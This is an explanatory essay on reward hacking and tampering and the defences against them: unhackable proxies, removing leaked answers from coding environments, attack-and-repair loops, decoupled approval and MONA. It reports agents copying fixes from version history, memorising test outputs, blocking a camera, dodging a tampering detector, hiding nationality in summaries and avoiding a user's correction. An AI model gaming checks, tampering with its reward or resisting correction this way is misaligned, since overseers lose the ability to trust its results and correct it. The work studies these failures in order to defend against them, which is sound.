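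Even where the theorem holds, the bonus can mislead an agent while it is learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses a navigation task with lava, in which the potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Halfway there, a step forward earns a bonus of at most 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5 because the episode ends and the potential jumps from −0.5 to 0. Over a whole episode, the agent collects the same discounted bonus whether it dies or reaches the goal, so only the task's own reward distinguishes the two outcomes. An agent that has not yet found the goal mainly sees that stepping into lava earns a large bonus.

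*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a mixed record for later extensions of potential-based shaping. Potentials that change over time still leave the best policy unchanged. But a 2015 method for turning any bonus into a potential-based one was found in 2022 to be capable of changing the best policy.

### How good a proxy has to be

Since shaping can't repair the original reward, the designer needs to know how closely that reward must match the intended task. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks two policies the opposite way to the true reward, so that no $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfy

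$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Ties are allowed. A proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does is unhackable, but it is no easier to find than the true reward. A proxy that gives every policy the same return is also unhackable, but it teaches the agent nothing. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other proxy qualifies.

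Whether a proxy reward can be exploited depends on which policies the agent can use. A workshop version of Skalse, Howe and colleagues' *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) has an example with three policies, which can be illustrated with a hypothetical game of Tetris. The designer values good play most, then bad play, then pausing, while the proxy counts completed rows.

| Policy | True value | Proxy (rows) |
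|---|---|---|
| Play well | 2 | 1 |
| Play badly | 1 | 0 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 |

If the agent can only play well, play badly or pause, the proxy is unhackable. It scores playing badly and pausing the same, but it never reverses a ranking. The proxy becomes hackable once the agent can choose at random. For example, an agent could play well with probability 0.4 and pause otherwise. This policy has a true value of 0.8 and a proxy value of 0.4, while playing badly has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. The proxy therefore ranks the random policy above playing badly, although the designer prefers playing badly.

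Skalse and colleagues proved that this always happens when the agent can use every stochastic policy, meaning every policy that picks its actions with some probability. Expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state, so it is linear in those counts. If each policy is a point on a map, located by its counts, then each reward function is a slope with straight contour lines. When the proxy's contours cross those of the true reward, moving in some direction increases the proxy return and decreases the true return. The stochastic policies fill a solid region of the map, so there is always room to move in that direction. The only exceptions are a flat proxy and one whose contours run parallel to the true ones and rise the same way.

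A finite set of policies appears as separate dots on the map. The designer can turn the proxy's contours slightly, until two dots first tie, without reversing the order of any pair. So for any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither flat nor equivalent to the true reward.

Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the proof also covers the policies within any fixed margin of the best. It covers almost deterministic policies too. Language models usually pick each word at random from a list of likely ones, so the negative result applies to them.

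But a proxy counts as hackable if an agent could hack it, even if it never does. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts reversals that an agent would never come across. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They conclude that designers should limit either the policies available to the agent or how hard it optimises the proxy.

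### Limiting how far the agent can go

Later work has turned that advice into training methods. *Correlated Proxies*, which calls the unhackable standard clearly too restrictive, asks only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as typical human behaviour. It then penalises the agent for visiting states and taking actions in proportions that differ from the reference. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the strength of this penalty as

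$$\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the proxy reward and $r$ is its correlation with the true reward. A correlation of 0.95 gives a penalty of about $0.31\sigma$, and one of 0.6 gives $0.8\sigma$. Maximising the penalised objective maximises a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The cost is that an agent tied to human play would probably not find anything like AlphaGo's move 37.

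*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a narrower guarantee, that a proxy repaired with feedback is unhackable relative to just two policies, the reference policy and the one that is best under the repaired proxy. This is much weaker than ruling out every reversal, but it covers the comparison that matters most when deciding whether to replace the old policy.

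A designer can also change the reward for caught hacks. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies training in which a weaker test grades every answer and a stronger one rechecks some of those that pass. Giving a caught hack the same reward as a failure may teach the model nothing. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and the four that pass are all hacks. The training method compares each attempt with the group's average, so if all four hacks are caught and rewarded as failures, no attempt differs from the average and the model has nothing to learn from.

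| Reward for a caught hack | Group average | Push on the hacks | Push on the honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nobody checks) | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 (same as failing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

If hacks earn 0, all eight attempts get the same reward, so training does not discourage the hacks. A reward of −1 exactly reverses the original push toward hacking. In general, if a pass earns $a$ and a failure earns $b$, a reward of $2b-a$ reverses the push.

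### Taking the answers out of the environment

Coding environments often contain the answers to their own tasks, which calls for changes to the environment. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a mixture of coding, terminal and office tasks. One set of coding tasks required the models to build a feature that already existed in the real project. In an early run, the models copied an existing implementation in 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of rewarded attempts, after finding it in build folders, packaged copies of the software and the caches of installation tools. On bug-fixing tasks, they retrieved the fix from the version history.

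Zhang and colleagues deleted the build artefacts, the installed copies of each project, the duplicate source folders and the history that exposed fixes. They also restored protected test files before grading, which guards against tampering rather than leaks.

The office tasks used by Zhang and colleagues show how much the size of a penalty matters. A language model helped to grade these tasks and was too lenient about invalid commands. One attempt earned full reward although the software had rejected 90 of its commands, and by step 95 of training every office attempt included rejected commands. Zhang and colleagues resumed training from an earlier version of the model and deducted 0.1 for each invalid command, with a minimum reward of 0. The problem returned by step 146. Shorter limits on each attempt also failed. Training became stable only when the first invalid command ended the attempt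 with no reward. Part of the reason may be that, with a minimum reward of 0, invalid commands after the tenth carried no further penalty.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe a larger effort in *Avalon-M1*. They audited 147 environments before training and every one to three days during it, and made 305 fixes in 114 of them. The table lists the kinds of reward hack they dealt with. Some environments had more than one.

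| Problem | Environments fixed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages reveal the answer | 60 | Report only correctness, scores and counts |
| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 | Correct the score for chance |
| A program meant to be written from scratch calls an existing one | 15 | Check the source code and how it was built |
| The solution is in files, history or online, or the grader trusts files the agent can change | 14 | Remove later history, add tests only at grading, restrict the network |
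| Reward rises with activity, or passive play does as well as active play | 11 | Pay only at the end and compare with passive play |
| The program contains a table of expected outputs | 2 | Generate new test cases each time |

Giving the same answer every time is the exploit most similar to pausing the game. In one environment, agents wrote software for drawing graphics, and 93% of one group of visible test cases expected an error. A program that always reported an error got a score about 80% as high as each of the top three. Another environment multiplied the pass rate on valid cases by the pass rate on invalid ones. Always answering "valid" earns $1 \times 0 = 0$, but flipping a coin earns $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. One repair is to use Youden's J, which adds the two rates and subtracts 1, so both strategies earn 0.

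Zarov and colleagues recommend that doing nothing always score about zero. This works only if honest attempts score above zero, which they don't in the Tetris example.

### Attacking the environment before training

Designers can look for exploits before training by having a model attack the tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model had to write a patch that passed the tests without fixing the bug, and Rajan ran the patches that passed alongside the correct fix to see whether they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%.

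The attackers saw the first 30 lines of the correct fix, which a model in training would not. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of the tasks. A patch can also differ from the official fix and still be acceptable, and differences on cases described in the bug report appeared in only 21.8%. The gap between the two attackers shows that the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

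Some teams run attack and repair as a loop. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), one model reads the grader's code but doesn't change it, and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. A judge decides whether it cheated, another model repairs the grader, and the attacker starts again on the repaired grader. According to Rajan, this method cut Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacking the Terminal-Bench benchmark from 69.9% to 12.1%.

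### Whether each patch exposes another exploit

A common objection is that patching never ends, because an agent that loses one exploit looks for the next. Zarov and colleagues saw this in one set of coding tasks. After they removed later versions of the code from the history, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Blocking all network access would have stopped the agents from installing software they needed, so the team allowed some addresses and blocked others.

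In another case, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code. To catch agents that memorised the expected outputs, the environment renamed variables and changed the spacing in its test programs. One agent built a lookup table that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and the agent scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. Deeper changes to the test programs made the table fail 98.6% of the time, but Zarov and colleagues consider newly generated programs the only complete fix.

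*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated rule-making, where each round added a rule against the latest loophole. Scores peaked early, but the models kept finding new loopholes through 100 rounds. Many of the new rules addressed the wording of an exploit rather than how it worked, so the models could comply with them and keep using the same exploit.

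Other results are more encouraging and suggest that the success of patching depends on the environment's design. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) cut the success of publicly known exploits from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal-Bench. On KernelBench, repairs made against a weaker attacker also completely stopped two stronger ones. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), a single round of patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable to new ones. The benchmarks that stayed secure isolated the agent well and scored it by fixed rules. The objection is therefore right about patches that block one route at a time, but weaker against repairs, such as generating new test programs, that remove what several routes have in common.

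Repairs can also block legitimate solutions. Zarov and colleagues corrected 23 environments that blocked legitimate programs or hid results. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. Another model rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only 1. Adding such tests without running them on a correct solution can make an exploitable task impossible to pass legitimately, like the tasks in ImpossibleBench.

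## Protecting the reward process from the agent

Fixing a game or a set of tests works only while the agent's reward still comes from the fixed rule. An agent that can rewrite the rule, or feed it false information, can undo the fix. The designer can take away the means of tampering, for example by running the grader on a separate machine. The designer can also build the agent so that tampering would gain it nothing. Everitt and colleagues focus on the agent's design because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences.

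### Judging the future by today's reward function

A standard agent adds up the rewards it expects, and each reward comes from whichever function is in use at the time. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent at step $k$ instead judges every future state by the function it has at step $k$:

$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current function: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

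An action at step $k$ can change $\Theta_{k+1}$ but comes too late to change $\Theta_k$, so editing the reward function can't directly raise the total that the agent maximises. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this approach in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the function rewards rocks until the user corrects it, and a standard agent earns most by setting both tiles to +1 and collecting everything. The outcomes look different if one fixed function judges them all:

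| Objects in the goal area | Worth per step under the starting function | Worth per step under the corrected function |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond | −1 | 1 |
| Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| The diamond and both rocks | 1 | −1 |

Under the starting reward function, pushing everything is worth less than pushing only the rocks, so an agent that plans with this function has no reason to use the tiles.

However, the agent switches to the new reward function whenever the function changes, so it may later undo its own work. The designer has to decide whether the agent should account for this when it plans.

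An agent that anticipates the change has a reason to avoid the user. After a visit, it would collect the diamond, which is worth −1 under its current reward function, so it walks around the user and pushes the rocks. This is an example of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that agents will try to preserve their goals. Avoiding the user is also tampering, so this version removes only one form of it.

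An agent that ignores the change will plan as if its present reward function would govern all its later choices. Visiting the user makes no difference to its planned total reward, so it has no reason to seek or avoid a visit. In the grid, the user stands next to the agent's starting position, so the agent receives the correction and then collects the diamond as intended.

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function sounds better than one that anticipates them, but it also won't protect that function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether this protection matters more than letting the user change the reward function. Some existing learning methods may already lean one way. SARSA rates an action by what the agent actually does next, so some variants may anticipate changes, while Q-learning assumes the best next action and may ignore them.

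Both versions assume that the reward function is private, meaning that changing it affects nothing else in the world, and that it depends only on the state of the world. If other agents could inspect the function, an agent might change it to convince them it will cooperate. The anticipating version also assumes that changes to the function reveal nothing about the world. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

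### Learning what the designer meant

Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that plan for corrections instead of ignoring them. A direct learning agent maximises the intended reward, $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$, but never observes $\Theta_*$, so it treats whatever the user does or says as evidence about $\Theta_*$. Corrupting that evidence would not change $\Theta_*$ and would make the agent worse at maximising the intended reward. In the grid, an agent that knows the user is reliable goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects the diamond. If the grid also had an unreliable source of corrections, the agent would disregard it.

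This depends heavily on how the agent interprets the evidence. The agent never sees the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's behaviour relates to that reward, and the designer has to specify the relationship. One proposal, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the user acts more or less rationally towards the intended task. But that assumption doesn't hold for data the agent has corrupted. And if the designer specifies the relationship wrongly, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

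A counterfactual agent does not need this relationship to be specified. It predicts which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and maximises that function. Suppose the safe policy in the grid is to go to the user and stay there. The user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so the agent collects the diamond, whatever the tiles currently show. Its actions cannot change what would have happened under the safe policy.

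The agent can make this prediction only if it can learn how the user updates the function, and if the user would respond the same way in both cases. It may also ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. For example, a user might notice a gap in the reward function only because of something the agent has just done.

Both designs leave the agent with a reason to get more information about the reward. This is usually desirable, but Everitt and colleagues note that the agent could forcefully interrogate the user to get that information. Both designs can also require a lot of computation. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining them with the ignoring version of current-function optimisation, so that the agent learns what the user wants but doesn't resist if the user changes how it learns.

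### Rewards that a fake diamond can't fool

These protections don't stop an agent from giving false information to an unchanged reward function. In the second grid, the agent can add four fake diamonds to its own view, and the function counts them.

A history-based reward function depends on everything the agent has observed and done, not just its latest observation. It could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stays put, which is the intended solution, so a detour to the tile that adds fake diamonds would get no reward. Such a function exists for any task that some deterministic policy reliably performs. But a designer who can write down the one rewarded sequence could program the agent to follow it. A useful function would have to reward success however the agent achieved it. A history-based function also offers no protection against being replaced, since it no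 longer affects the agent's reward afterwards.

Hibbard proposed a belief-based reward function, which calculates reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. To predict what it will see once the fake diamonds are gone, the agent has to keep track of the real one. So even with four fakes taped to its view, the agent can still represent a world with one diamond, and the reward function can base the reward on that one diamond.

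The reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one predictive model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. Here too, an agent can either anticipate such changes, which gives it a reason to preserve its model, or ignore them. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is done, since beliefs contain no more information than the history behind them.

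Everitt and colleagues combine belief-based rewards with the version of current-function optimisation that ignores future changes to the reward function. Under their assumptions, the resulting agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with the reward function or its input. They reached these conclusions by analysing diagrams and small grid environments, and left building and testing practical algorithms to later work.

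### A reward stored in blocks

Researchers can run such tests in REALab, the simulated world that stores the agent's reward as the distance between two blocks. Kumar and colleagues suggest checking an agent design there before using it where tampering is possible.

In one task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple is worth 10 but ends the episode, and the agent has to stand on a sensor to unlock the room that contains it. The best plan is to collect the small apples first. Kumar and colleagues describe how three kinds of agent behaved:

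- An agent trained on immediate rewards ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around.
- An agent that learned to imitate a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone, though it scored somewhat lower than the demonstrator.
- An agent that received advice on the long-term value of each action, and maximised that advice one step at a time, collected apples until its path took it close to the blocks. Then it picked them up.

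The last agent had no reason to walk over to the blocks, because doing so would increase its reward only later. Once the blocks were within reach, tampering increased its reward immediately.

Good behaviour in such a test can still be misleading. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on a set of safety grids. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on allowing itself to be interrupted, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile and concluded that it must have picked the item up. Evaluators therefore also need to find out why an agent behaves as it does.

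### Asking about a different action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, begin with a supervisor who rates actions by their long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the best rating at each step. That alone doesn't remove the reason to tamper, as the third REALab agent showed. They therefore have the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It performs one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from the rating it receives.

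A hypothetical example shows why this works. Suppose the agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to the rating received in that step.

| Action taken | Action asked about | True rating | Rating received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 1 | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 10 |

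An ordinary agent always asks for feedback on the action it takes, so it receives only the ratings in the top and bottom rows. Tampering gets 10 and work gets 1, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent receives ratings from all four rows. If it tampers with probability $p$, the average rating is $1 + 10p$ when it asks about work and $10p$ when it asks about tampering. However often the agent tampers, work is rated 1 higher, the same difference as in the supervisor's true ratings.

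The same thing happens in the policy-gradient version, which updates the policy's parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\tilde{d}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

where $\tilde{d}$ is the rating received and $k$ is the action the agent asked about. A bonus that doesn't depend on $k$ pushes the policy in directions that cancel out on average. Single updates can still go the wrong way, because the bonus arrives with whichever question the agent happened to ask.

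The guarantee holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every rating, an assumption that Uesato and colleagues admit is too strong for many real settings. In the example, suppose tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. Questions about work now receive 1 and questions about tampering receive $10p$, so the agent learns to tamper if it already does so more than 10% of the time. Below 10%, it still learns to do the work. This fits their suggestion that the method might still work in such cases if the agent rarely tries the action in question. If tampering replaces every rating with a constant, the agent can learn nothing from the ratings while the tampering lasts.

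They tested the method on the apple task in REALab. The ratings came from a network trained on the true reward, so the simulated supervisor was much better informed than most people would be. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading on the blocks ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
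| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Rating of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled rating, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Rating of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled rating, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent that had nothing to gain from the blocks still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, presumably by bumping into them, so the decoupled policy-gradient agent did about as well as possible. Most of the improvement over standard training came from using long-term ratings and looking only one step ahead. Adding decoupling removed most or all of the remaining tampering. Each agent's figures are averages of only two training runs, but the results varied little between runs except for the standard agent.

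Detecting and punishing tampering did worse than any of these methods. The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each one a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, that agent tampered without the detector ending the episode.

### Looking one step ahead

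Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, relies on short-sightedness without decoupling. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to choose the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Later rewards have no influence on how training judges the action. If a plan takes several steps to pay off, the agent learns it only if each step looks good to the overseer.

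Camera Dropbox tests for sensor tampering on a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an honest agent delivers only one box. An agent that first blocks the camera's view with one box can deliver both. The agent loses 0.01 points per step and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so blocking the camera adds less than 0.5 points in penalties and earns 1 more point.

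The overseer's approval came from an agent that solves the task as intended. Blocking the camera doesn't help deliver one box, so it earns little approval, and the agent gets no credit at that moment for the second box. In the released data, according to *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

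Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and it learned to stop. This test addresses the possibility that a short-sighted agent avoids tampering only because it never discovers how.

This experiment used perfect approval. With noisy approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the intended task less reliably. Letting it look further ahead helped, but looking too far ahead led it to block the camera again. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without tampering, though finding it requires knowing what tampering looks like. The agent could safely look further ahead when blocking the camera took more boxes.

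Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one learned from examples. The best version never blocked the camera, but it completed the task only 11.9% of the time. That run trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have needed more training.

An agent trained with MONA generally misses strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues say such an agent would have struggled to find AlphaGo's move 37. They don't recommend the method for today's systems, where they think people can still catch and fix most reward hacking.

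Lower measured reward can come with better real performance, though. In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on separate, properly written tests.

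The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, although knowing it helped the model decide correctly on the training data. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement of a summary with the result a frozen copy of the model got by deciding from it, the summaries began to convey nationality through their tone.

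### Taking away the means

Designs that remove the incentive depend on their assumptions, including that training produces an agent that pursues the stated objective. Turner's argument that agents learn habits instead of pursuing reward applies to this assumption too. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA stops training from encouraging multi-step hacks, but that a model could still pursue them because of a character it acquired in some other way.

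Keeping the reward process out of the agent's reach doesn't depend on the agent's goals. Kumar and colleagues note that most existing training already keeps it out of reach. Simulators keep the reward channel outside the simulation, and the computers that calculate a robot's rewards are often in a different place from the robot. For coding agents, the equivalent is to restore protected test files before grading, as Zhang and colleagues did.

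Isolation gets harder when the task and the feedback share a channel. A robot that moves boxes needn't go near its supervisor, but an assistant whose job is to talk to its user can't avoid influencing the person who rates it. Isolation also has to hold against every action the agent can find, so Everitt and colleagues don't expect it to work indefinitely as agents improve. For a coding agent today, it takes little effort and doesn't require changing how the agent learns. For an assistant that learns from its user's ratings, preventing tampering depends more on the agent's design.

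Neither approach repairs a badly chosen reward, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. The boat in CoastRunners makes the difference concrete:

| Repair | Circling the lagoon | Rewriting the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only finishing the race | No longer pays | Still pays |
| Judge the future by the current reward function | Still pays | No longer pays |
| Compute the score where the boat can't reach it | Still pays | Impossible |

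Circling earns a high score from the unchanged function, so an agent that is perfectly loyal to that function will circle.

Even a tamper-proof grader would pass a fix that a coding agent had copied from the project's history. *BenchShield* (2026), which checks whether agents cross the boundaries around a grader, acknowledges that an agent can stay within every boundary and still exploit a weak definition of success.

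MONA is a partial exception because it also discourages gaming that takes several steps, such as hiding nationality in a loan summary, as long as the overseer doesn't approve of the early steps. But it doesn't remove the incentive to game the reward in a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent could still write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

### Whether blocking one route opens another

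Blocking one route to reward can make the next best one the best available, even though that route is no more rewarding than before. An agent that can no longer edit its tests might therefore look for leaked answers. This should depend on how easily it finds them and whether using them is more rewarding than honest work.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its agents edit code to improve a machine learning model, on tasks such as assessing credit risk or classifying images. An agent can tamper by changing the program that measures the model's accuracy, or exploit the environment by training the model on the test data. The researchers locked the measuring program, blocked access to the test data, did both, or did neither. They used scripted attacks that tried both routes, and agents asked only to improve the result.

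| Protection | Scripted tampering | Scripted use of test data | Freely acting agents that cheated successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | 50% |
| Locked measurement | Fails | Succeeds | 0% |
| Blocked test data | Succeeds | Fails | 50% |
| Both | Fails | Fails | 0% |

The scripted attacks confirm that each protection blocks only the attack it was designed to stop. The freely acting agents tried to change the measuring program in about half of their runs but never used the test data, even after the researchers locked the measurement. The lock increased these agents' median running time by about 25–31%.

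This is weak evidence against displacement. The models were small and weren't trained on the results, so they had no chance to learn that one route had closed and another was open. They also hadn't used the test data when nothing was protected, so they may never have considered it. The count of attempts includes any edit to the measuring program, even a harmless one.

Agents that do learn from the results seem more likely to switch. The REALab agent that trained against a detector switched from one form of tampering to another, finding a way to move the blocks that was harder to detect. In Zarov and colleagues' coding environments, agents that lost access to later versions of a project switched to another exploit, downloading the fix from the internet. Neither case shows an agent moving from an exploit to tampering, or the reverse, because its first route was closed.

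Model developers can look for other exploits in advance. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, the developers repeated rounds of attack and repair until the attacking agent could no longer find a working exploit. The agent found many exploits that the developers hadn't seen during training. Such a search shows which exploits are possible, but a model in training may not be as persistent as an agent whose task is to find them.

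Closing exploits could also reduce tampering if a model learns a general habit of cheating. In Anthropic's experiment with increasingly serious cheats, training the model to stop flattering reduced tampering but didn't eliminate it, so the reward code of a model like that one would still need protection. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) warns, however, that the experiment's artificial sequence of tasks may not resemble ordinary training.
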